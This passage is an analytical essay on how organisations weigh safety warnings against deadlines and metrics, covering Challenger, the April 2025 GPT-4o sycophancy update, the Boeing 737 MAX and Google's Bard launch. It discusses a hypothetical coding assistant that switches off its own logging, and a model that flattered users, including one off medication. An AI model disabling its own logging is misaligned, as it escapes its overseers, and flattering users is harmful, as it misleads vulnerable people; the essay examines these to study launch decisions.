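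Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analysed the 23 flights in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of an event changes with a condition such as temperature. If p is the chance of damage to any one of the six first rings in the joints between segments, and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their basic model is:

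log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × t

In the model, each ring has about a 5% chance of damage at 70°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F, which gives an average of about five damaged rings out of six at 31°F. On seven earlier flights, joints had held even though damaged. Dalal and colleagues separately estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure as at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F.

These estimates are uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than the coldest flight in the data. The statisticians also knew what had happened to Challenger when they chose their methods. But NASA did not need a precise figure to see that waiting for warmer weather would probably make the flight much safer.

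### The argument over the charts

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte partly blamed Thiokol's engineers for the Challenger launch, arguing that they had the right theory but presented it badly. None of the charts they faxed to NASA showed O-ring damage against temperature for every flight. Tufte drew one that did, and extended it to the temperatures forecast for the launch, which were far lower than those at any previous launch.

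Wade Robison, Boisjoly and two colleagues replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that Tufte had misunderstood the engineers' case. The engineers were worried about gas blowing past the rings, but Tufte's chart combined this with other kinds of damage. Robison and his colleagues also objected that Tufte had used temperatures the engineers did not have that evening and had mixed O-ring temperatures with air temperatures.

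Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the reply makes Tufte's criticism look harsh. The engineers had only a few hours to prepare, and Lund testified that they were still making charts as they sent them. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* also notes doubts about how much of the data anyone had gathered in one place by then. Even the Commission used O-ring temperatures in one chapter and air temperatures in another, so its counts differ slightly.

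A complete chart might still have helped, because it would have answered the objection about the leak at 75°F. One warm flight with a leak is much less reassuring next to four cold flights that all had damage. But the chart would not have proved that a seal would fail at 31°F, and NASA's managers already knew that Thiokol's engineers thought the cold was dangerous. Under NASA's usual burden of proof, the charts the engineers did send should have been enough to stop the launch.

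### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

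The managers could not have got their figure of 1 in 100,000 from the flight record. Even at a risk of 1 in 100, the first 24 flights had a 79% chance of all succeeding (0.99²⁴), so their success barely favoured the lower estimate. The accident was much stronger evidence, and it favoured the higher estimate. One loss in 25 flights is nearly 800 times as likely at a risk of 1 in 100 as at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

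Rockets in general had failed much more often than the managers' figure implied. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the risk below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

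The gap does not prove that engineers always judge risk better than managers. For the shuttle's main engines, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300 and NASA's managers said 1 in 100,000. Rocketdyne's estimate was closer to the managers' than to that of Marshall's engineers, perhaps because Rocketdyne had built the engines. Feynman also gathered his evidence after the accident, when hindsight may have affected what people told him. The gap also does not show that managers were lying, since some may have believed their own figure.

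A manager who believes that disaster is very unlikely will see little reason to listen to a warning. Suppose an engineer presents evidence that multiplies the odds of disaster by 100. A manager who started at 1 in 100 should now put the chance at about 50%, but one who started at 1 in 100,000 will put it at only about 1 in 1,000. The second manager may feel that he has taken the engineer seriously and still see no reason to delay.

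### How damage became normal

Diane Vaughan developed her idea of the normalization of deviance to explain why experienced people kept launching shuttles with seals that burned. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she described a repeating process in which engineers found something unexpected, officially reported it, studied it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Each safe flight then became part of the case for accepting the same problem next time.

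The O-rings were not meant to burn, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, one burned away by 0.053 inches. Thiokol later calculated that the loss could not exceed 0.090 inches and showed in a laboratory that a ring could still seal after losing 0.095 inches, a margin of about 5%. The nozzle ring that failed to seal in April 1985 had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. NASA blamed a leak test run at too low a pressure, raised the pressure and kept flying.

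Officials also claimed a "safety factor of three", because the burns on one flight had gone only a third as deep as a ring could withstand. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because its designers did not expect the beam to crack at all.

The Commission put more emphasis on managers' misconduct than Vaughan did. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed the rules. Waivers were an ordinary procedure with its own paperwork. Mulloy testified that he had not told Aldrich about the teleconference because nobody had broken a launch rule and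 the people responsible for the boosters had settled the matter.

Vaughan's explanation also covers the engineers, who had accepted burned O-rings for years and worked in a culture that expected numbers. Boisjoly was right, but his "away from goodness" was a weak argument by that culture's standards.

NASA could replace managers who broke the rules and enforce the rules better, but if the managers had followed the rules, their replacements would probably make similar mistakes. The loss of Columbia 17 years later, after NASA had come to accept falling foam, supports Vaughan's account. But her account doesn't excuse everyone, because NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and the Rogers Commission found that Marshall had not done so. Normalization also explains the years of accepting damage better than it explains the last evening, when the engineers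 said they no longer thought the situation was normal.

### Near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people respond to lucky escapes. In one experiment, students, NASA staff and contractors read about a manager who was short of time before the launch of an unmanned spacecraft. He skipped a peer review and did not investigate a possible design flaw.

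Everyone read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings: the spacecraft worked perfectly, the flaw caused a problem but the position of the sun happened to save the mission, or the flaw destroyed the mission. People rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the perfect flight, but lower after the failure, although only luck separated the failure from the escape.

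In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and decided whether to drive it through a likely dust storm. Those who learned that it had already driven through storms unharmed were more willing to drive. They judged the drive less risky, even though they had the same information as the others about the odds of damage.

People can reasonably learn something from a safe outcome. Suppose an engineer thinks a storm is equally likely to have a 5% or a 20% chance of wrecking the rover, an average of 12.5%. After three safe drives, she should lower her estimate only slightly, to about 10.6%. The participants had even less reason to change their minds because they already knew the odds.

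The missions were imaginary, and nobody's life or career depended on the choices. In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that a near miss made people more cautious rather than bolder when it drew their attention to how close they had come to disaster. At the teleconference, Boisjoly saw the black grease as a sign that a seal had almost failed, while Mulloy could point out that every shuttle had returned safely.

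### What an AI test can prove

An evaluation can show that a danger exists much more easily than it can show that there is none. If one tester gets a model to write a working cyberattack, the company knows the model can do it. But fifty testers could fail either because the model can't do it or because they didn't find the right approach.

When objectors have to prove that a model is unsafe, a company that tests less will find fewer reasons to delay. But nobody could release a model if they had to prove that it would never do harm. Testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure even to show, with 95% confidence, that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 runs under test conditions. They need about 300,000 to show that it happens less than once in 100,000.

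A company can avoid both extremes by deciding before the tests how much evidence is enough and what happens if it falls short. For the coding assistant, it could delay the release until the model completes 3,000 runs without ever switching off its own logging. The people who want to release the model would then have to fix the fault and pass the test, and the researcher would not have to prove that her three failures will happen again at the customer's office. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts also puts the burden on the people who want to continue.

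The product head might find this too strict and offer to release the assistant and watch it closely for a month. That plan would be reasonable for many faults but poor for this one. NASA could recover its boosters from the sea and see which O-rings had burned, but an assistant that switches off its own logging may leave no record of what it did next. A month without reported incidents would therefore be weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

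## When user metrics outweigh expert testers: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

The product head also has a reason to release the new version of the assistant, since users in a small trial preferred it. In April 2025, OpenAI had a similar result for an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, but some of its expert testers warned that the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered people. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to please users at the expense of being honest or useful.

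OpenAI has since described the release as "the wrong call". No other AI company has admitted so plainly to overruling its testers.

### How OpenAI reviewed an update

OpenAI trained its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

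The finished model then went through several checks. Offline evaluations, which use prepared prompts instead of live users, scored its maths, coding, chat and personality. Expert testers talked with it in the "vibe check". Safety evaluations mostly tested whether a malicious user could get it to do direct harm, though some covered its answers to questions about suicide or health. Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test.

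Safety evaluations are the only tests that OpenAI describes as able to block a launch. It also had some tests for deception and other misbehaviour, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. The expert testers who did the vibe check had no veto. No test before launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had written in its guide for its models that they should not be sycophantic. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the review.

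### From HH to the rollback

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The engineers tried these on users, and a version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

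Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check. A member told the reporters that HH felt off. It did too much to keep the conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists replies that were more worrying. When a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking the truth "so clearly and powerfully".

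By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He had worked at Dropbox and Instacart before joining OpenAI in 2022 to help develop products. In early 2023, the company started tracking how often people used ChatGPT, and Turley recalled that some colleagues saw no reason to care. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

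Turley's background resembles that of the product head in the example, but this is weak evidence of how he weighed the testers' warning. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that he made the final decision, or what he had heard from Model Behavior. OpenAI writes only that "we decided to launch the model". In July 2025, Georgetown Law still listed who had authorised the release as an open question.

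### How clearly anyone had flagged flattery

The two main accounts differ on what the testers had said. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Both accounts could be true. The team may have discussed flattery in its own channel and then reported a problem with tone, leaving the decision-makers with a much vaguer warning. But if the decision-makers had read the channel, they knew what "off" meant and released HH anyway. OpenAI had an interest in describing the warning as vague, while some of the reporters' sources were anonymous and spoke months later, when the update's outcome was known. Internal records could show which account is right. In June 2026,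 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

The company also had earlier warnings. Some staff had said that relying too heavily on user signals could make the model unsafe, according to *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Low (2025). In March, Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked some of his lieutenants to look into it. Neither warning was about HH, but anyone who knew of both would have had more reason to ask the testers what they meant.

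### Why the numbers won

OpenAI describes the choice as whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". That framing puts the burden of proof on the testers, who had only their impressions to offer as evidence.

User metrics depend on someone's judgment about what to count, even though they look neutral. A return rate counts a user as a success whether he comes back because ChatGPT fixed his spreadsheet or because it tells him he is a genius. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use did the damage, since lonely people may simply use it more, but it is still a reason not to treat every extra visit as good news.

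The A/B test also wasn't independent of the training, because its measures included the same kind of clicks that OpenAI had used to train the update. A model that had learned to flatter people for approval would therefore do well in the test because of that fault. Choosing the version users liked best out of several made this more likely. One person who worked on GPT-4o told The Wall Street Journal that a company can train a model to share users' preferences and then "max out the score".

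Numbers are also easy to compare and defend. A manager can rank HH against other candidates by return rate and point to a chart if someone later questions the release, but has only a colleague's impression to justify delaying a popular update. This probably influences many launch decisions, though neither account shows that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way.

Someone could have measured the testers' impression by giving HH and the previous version the same 100 bad business ideas and counting how many each one praised. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's own tests were still under way. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, wrote that the company "hadn't run the right tests".

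A nontechnical manager could have checked much of this objection himself. The product head in the example can't tell why an assistant switched off its logging, but he could spend an afternoon describing foolish plans to a chatbot and notice that it praised them all. He would be less likely to discover how such praise affects someone who is losing touch with reality and talks to the chatbot for eight hours a day.

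### A harm too rare for the test

Even if OpenAI had looked for users in crisis during the A/B test, it might have missed a large increase. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure comes from a later period and includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT, but it gives a rough idea of how rare such cases are.

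Imagine that 10,000 people use the old version for a week, 10,000 use the new one, and the new one doubles the rate:

old version: 10,000 × 0.0007 = 7 cases

new version: 10,000 × 0.0014 = 14 cases

Even if the update made no difference, 21 cases would split at least as unevenly as 14 and 7 about 19% of the time, so most analysts would not treat this gap as evidence of harm. The counts would also vary between tests, with about an 8% chance that the group with the harmful version would have no more cases than the other group.

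The same test measures what people like very well. If each of 10,000 users compares two answers and 52% prefer the new version's, chance alone would produce a result this lopsided only about once in 16,000 tests. Users' slight preference would then almost certainly be real, while a doubling of psychiatric crises would look like noise to the manager.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, the company would need about 34,000 users in each group. To detect a 10% increase, it would need about 2.4 million in each. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the company could find enough people. But if the update doubled the rate, the test with 34,000 users per group would cause about 24 additional cases. Across all 500 million users, the same doubling would mean 350,000 more people showing signs of crisis each week.

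These calculations assume that the company can count cases perfectly, which it can't. OpenAI notes that a system for finding rare conversations has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real ones. If such a system caught every real case but wrongly flagged 0.5% of everyone else, the counts would be about 57 and 64 instead of 7 and 14, and the doubling would be almost invisible until someone read the conversations.

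In April 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. User preferences could not substitute for that search. When OpenAI later tested a feature that helps ChatGPT recognise danger building up over a conversation, it found no meaningful user preference for answers with or without the feature, since most people never have a conversation in which it matters.

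### The case for releasing HH

OpenAI's decision was easier to defend on 24 April than it is now. Every formal result was favourable, while some testers, by the company's account, had a feeling they could not explain precisely. Advice that vague is hard for any manager to use. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it might have released few of them if it had stopped whenever an experienced tester disliked the tone. If the testers were right, the company could restore the old version within days.

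But the vagueness of the testers' objections was a better reason to ask them for details than to launch. Asking for their five worst conversations would have taken a day, and neither account includes evidence that OpenAI had to release the update that week.

The ease of reversal is a stronger argument, but it depends on which version the company restores. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. GG was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and To Vima's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the restored model as still sycophantic. Users mocked HH's crude flattery within hours, but GG was milder, so it drew less ridicule and stayed in use.

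Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted almost 50 cases in which someone went through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine others went to hospital. A support group, the Human Line Project, has compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o. Reporters and support groups hear from people who were harmed, so these counts cannot show how common such crises are or how many would have happened anyway. The counts also cover many months, while HH was public for only about four days, and nobody has shown how much harm HH itself did.

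Some users believe GPT-4o helped them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says it talked him out of a suicide attempt. But even Altman said in October 2025 that the model "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". A safer model was also possible. When clinicians compared answers in difficult mental health conversations, they found 39% fewer undesired responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

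By then, withdrawing GPT-4o had become hard. OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, but so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers and did not retire it until 13 February 2026. OpenAI could withdraw HH in a few days because hardly anyone had grown attached to it. A product that wins users by flattering them gets harder to withdraw the longer it stays on the market, and the people it affects most may fight hardest to keep it.

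### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its post-mortem of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its review and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

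The company has kept part of this promise. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, and its *GPT-5.1 System Card* describes both as part of the review before release. In these tests, simulated users now hold long conversations with the model, so the company can look for rare harms without exposing thousands of real people to them. OpenAI can also stop some models early, since its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, mentions an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. However, none of the overview's seven main points concerns sycophancy or personality.

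Twice in 2026, OpenAI released a default ChatGPT model that scored worse than its predecessor on tests about self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reported the first decline in March. The company released the model after experiments with live users showed no increase in undesirable answers, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) system card reported a larger problem. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the new model's messages complied with policy, down from 96.7% for the version it replaced, so the share that broke policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI considered the decline in compliance statistically significant. The company again cited live experiments that showed no increase in violations, released the model, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

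These decisions were better informed than the one in April 2025. OpenAI had a test for the harm, published the bad result and checked live conversations for dangerous answers instead of relying on what users liked. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, so nobody should expect one message in ten to break the policy in ordinary use. The August model scored higher on this test than the model released in March, which scored 81.6%. OpenAI had never promised to stop a launch over every lower score.

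Still, both times the company went ahead on reassuring results from live users when another kind of evidence pointed to danger. Live experiments can detect a rise in rare harms only if enough people take part, and OpenAI did not give the number of participants alongside either result. If the August experiments included millions of users, they are good evidence that the model was safe enough, but with 10,000 users they could easily have missed a doubling in the rate of rare harms.

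Commercial pressure to raise user metrics has not weakened either. In October 2025, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year. In a December memo, Altman asked for "better use of user signals". OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it balances such feedback with expert review and had adjusted its training to keep user signals from becoming too powerful.

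Outsiders can't tell whether a tester's impression has stopped a launch since HH. OpenAI publishes system cards for models it releases, so if the Model Behavior team had persuaded the company not to release another update, the public would probably never have heard of it.

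## Deadlines, rivals and the cost of delay

The product head may believe everything the researcher tells him about the three failures and still release the assistant on Monday. He only has to think that a two-week delay would be worse than the risk of releasing it, and for him personally that may be true.

### Who pays for waiting

If the manager delays the assistant's release, the large customer will complain on Monday, the sales team will miss its target, and everyone will know whose decision it was. If he releases it and it does harm, the harm may fall mostly on people outside the company and come months later, when he may have another job.

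Suppose a delay would cost the company $500,000 and remove the risk. A failure would do $20 million of damage, but the company would pay for only $5 million of it. Missing the date would cost the product head a $20,000 bonus. A failure would cost him $100,000 in lost pay and prospects, but only if someone traced it to his decision, which has a 50% chance. Waiting is worth its price when the chance of failure is above these levels:

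everyone affected: $500,000 ÷ $20 million = 2.5%

the company: $500,000 ÷ $5 million = 10%

the product head: $20,000 ÷ ($100,000 × 0.5) = 40%

If everyone agrees that the chance of failure is 5%, a delay would be best overall, but neither the company nor the product head has a financial reason to wait. At 20%, the company should want the delay, but the product head would still lose money by it. These figures are invented. They leave out his conscience, which may matter more to him than a bonus, and the benefit to customers of getting the new version sooner.

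A public date makes waiting more expensive. Before the company promised the customer a Monday start, a two-week delay might have cost $50,000, and a 1% chance of failure would have justified waiting. After the promise, the same delay costs $500,000 and the chance of failure must be at least 10% to justify it, although the researcher's evidence hasn't changed. Testers need a nearly finished model, so many of their objections come when a delay costs most.

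A rival's launch can have the same effect, because customers tired of waiting may sign elsewhere. A financing round can have a much stronger one. If investors are about to value the company at $2 billion, and a late launch would lower that by 1%, the delay costs its owners $20 million. That is four times what the company would pay for a failure, so if it considered only money, it would release the assistant even if failure were certain.

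### The promise behind the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces many of the aircraft's problems to Boeing's commercial aim of avoiding simulator training for pilots. Boeing was competing with the A320neo, a new aircraft from its European rival Airbus. It wanted pilots who flew the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, which would save airlines money. Boeing told airlines about these savings years before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had decided what training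 to require. In a 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

This promise made safety improvements expensive if they changed what pilots had to learn. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed adding synthetic airspeed, which estimates an aircraft's speed from other data, such as satellite positioning, when the normal instruments fail. Boeing's 787 already had it. A technical pilot replied that making it standard would change an emergency checklist and "likely jeopardize the Program directive" on training. This objection was about the sales promise and would apply however much safer the feature made the aircraft.

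A year later, an internal Boeing document recommended synthetic airspeed for the 737. It was one of eight changes meant to prevent pilots from losing control of Boeing aircraft. Such losses of control had killed 1,493 people on board between 2002 and 2011. According to an engineer's internal complaint, reported by the Seattle Times, staff raised the idea three times with managers, who rejected it because of cost and training. The complaint says Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, made the final decision. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, said he first learned of the proposal from the press. He told the House Committee that Boeing had a detailed process for considering changes, and sometimes rejected them because of schedule or cost, or because the aircraft did not need them.

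Synthetic airspeed might not have prevented either crash. It could have given the Indonesian crew another clue that a sensor had failed, but the Ethiopian crew worked that out without it and still crashed.

The training promise also affected how Boeing described MCAS. In 2013, employees planned to present it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share this finding with the FAA, and by its reading of the rules, it did not have to.

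Teal and Leverkuhn were experienced aviation managers, so the case is better evidence about incentives than about technical ignorance. Leverkuhn had countdown clocks put in the conference room where senior managers met, one for the aircraft's first power-on and one for its first flight. He called them an "excitement generator" but also said that one of the programme's mantras was "the value of a day". After the first flight, in January 2016, Boeing rewarded Teal with restricted stock options. The House Committee describes no comparable reward for anyone who identified a reason to delay.

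Boeing also rewarded employees who helped keep airlines from requiring simulator training for pilots. In 2017, its chief technical pilot for the 737 boasted that he had saved the company "a sick amount" of money by talking airlines out of extra training. His team had received a company award the year before. In 2022, a federal jury acquitted him of fraud charges connected with the MAX.

In January 2020, Boeing changed its mind and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. That month it estimated the cost of the crashes at $19 billion. If it had paid $1 million on each of the roughly 5,000 MAX aircraft ordered by 2018, it would have spent about $5 billion. Managers who knew both figures in advance and considered only the company's money would have found that payment worthwhile only if they put the chance of disaster above 26% (5 ÷ 19). No regulator would let an airliner fly with a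 risk anywhere near that high, so the company's own costs were a bad guide to how much to spend on safety.

Democratic staff wrote the House Committee's report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the aircraft's certification complied with the rules. These are reasons for some caution about the report's harsher judgements, but many of its facts come from Boeing's own emails and from interviews with the managers concerned. The problem also seems to have continued after those managers' time. In 2024, an expert panel that the FAA convened on Congress's orders found a disconnect over safety culture between Boeing's senior managers and other staff.

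### A request to stop the factory

In June 2018, before either 737 MAX crash, Ed Pierson asked Boeing to pause production of the plane. Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, and a former naval squadron commander. He wrote to Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, that he was hesitant about putting his own family on a Boeing airplane. He said that 38 unfinished aircraft were standing outside, that workers were exhausted, and that schedule pressure was leading them to bypass established procedures.

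Campbell replied early the next morning. He agreed that tired people should not be building aircraft and wrote that quality came before schedule. But five weeks passed before the two men met. Pierson testified that when he told Campbell the military would stop in such a situation, Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." The remark is known only from Pierson's account. In his emails, Campbell said he was already dealing with the problems. Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson retired early in August.

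Campbell could judge this objection without technical knowledge, by counting the unfinished aircraft and looking up the overtime. His reply suggests he believed much of it. If so, the objection passed the first three stages and failed at the fourth.

A halt would have been expensive. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX. At the peak rate of 52 planes a month, a one-month halt would have postponed $624 million to $780 million in profits. The Seattle Times reported that when groups of workers asked about a pause, managers said it was impossible because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and the share price.

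But most of the profit would only have been delayed, because Boeing had thousands of orders and an airline cannot replace its fleet quickly. Managers easily confuse delayed profit with lost profit. The product head should ask how much of the $500,000 the company would never recover. If the large customer would complain but still sign, a delay costs much less than it seems to.

The House Committee attributes the crashes mainly to MCAS and false sensor readings. It does not show that tired workers caused either, so Pierson's warning does not explain the crashes. Halting production for a month would probably not have changed MCAS.

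### Google's code red

Fear of a rival has more basis in AI, where users can switch products in minutes. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) uses internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees to describe how ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 affected Google.

Google had done much of the research behind chatbots but had been cautious about releasing one. In December 2022, its leaders declared a "code red". Employees said leaders decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment. That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the responsible innovation group that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products' readiness in several areas. Child safety still needed 100%, but for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough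 instead of 99%. Google had a new competitor, which was a commercial reason to accept lower scores but did not reduce the harm a biased answer could do.

Google asked staff to try its chatbot, Bard, before releasing it in March 2023. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February, an employee had written on an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

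In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. She replied that the decision was not hers alone. She had added to the team's list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who chose a limited experimental launch with more safeguards and disclaimers. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

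If Gennai's account is right, the objection listed more risks when it reached senior leaders than when it was first raised, and they went ahead anyway. They had some grounds for doing so. A chatbot's false answers are often easy to check, few people would rely on one to land a plane, and some Google staff thought Bard was safer than its competitors. Bloomberg's sources also included people whose side had lost the argument. Still, employees who worked on ethics said speaking up had become futile. Even a launch that does little harm can discourage employees from raising later warnings, which may be about something worse.

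### OpenAI in 2024 and 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. An anonymous employee told The Washington Post, in a passage quoted by The Verge, that the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". "We basically failed at the process," the employee said. The Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into one week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

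Most companies plan a launch before the last test is finished, so a launch party booked in advance does not prove that the tests were poor. But a fixed date does change the purpose of testing. If the tests need three weeks and the company has one, staff have to choose which tests to shorten, and a test that could still stop the launch is the most inconvenient one to run in full.

The clearest recent example comes from the months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026; reprinted in Business Standard, 2026), The New York Times reports, based on messages its reporters saw, that two employees emailed top executives that they were worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could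 come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

Because the executives answered by talking about the schedule, it was unclear whether they believed the warning. They may have thought the monitoring was good enough, or agreed that it was poor and decided to accept the risk. They had not disputed the employees' evidence, so the employees could not tell what evidence would change the decision.

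Better monitoring also doesn't have to stop the tests, although the answer presents speed and monitoring as alternatives. Monitoring better takes engineers and computing power, but OpenAI already had tools for it.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to Yang's Chinese-language summary for DoNews (2026). He said OpenAI had slowed some AI development and was changing how it does research and testing, but needed to improve faster. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that OpenAI has also paused training of its most advanced model and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. If better monitoring would have prevented even part of that disruption, it would probably have saved more time than it took.

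Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, while Sam Altman was not deeply involved. As at Boeing, having senior leaders with technical knowledge did not remove the pressure to meet a deadline.

The New Yorker published a longer account of commercial pressure at OpenAI in 2026. According to Tech Brew, the article alleged that Altman repeatedly gave low priority to safety commitments he had championed in public, and it drew on memos compiled by Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei. Amodei now runs a rival company, so his notes are more useful as a record of what he thought at the time than as a neutral history.

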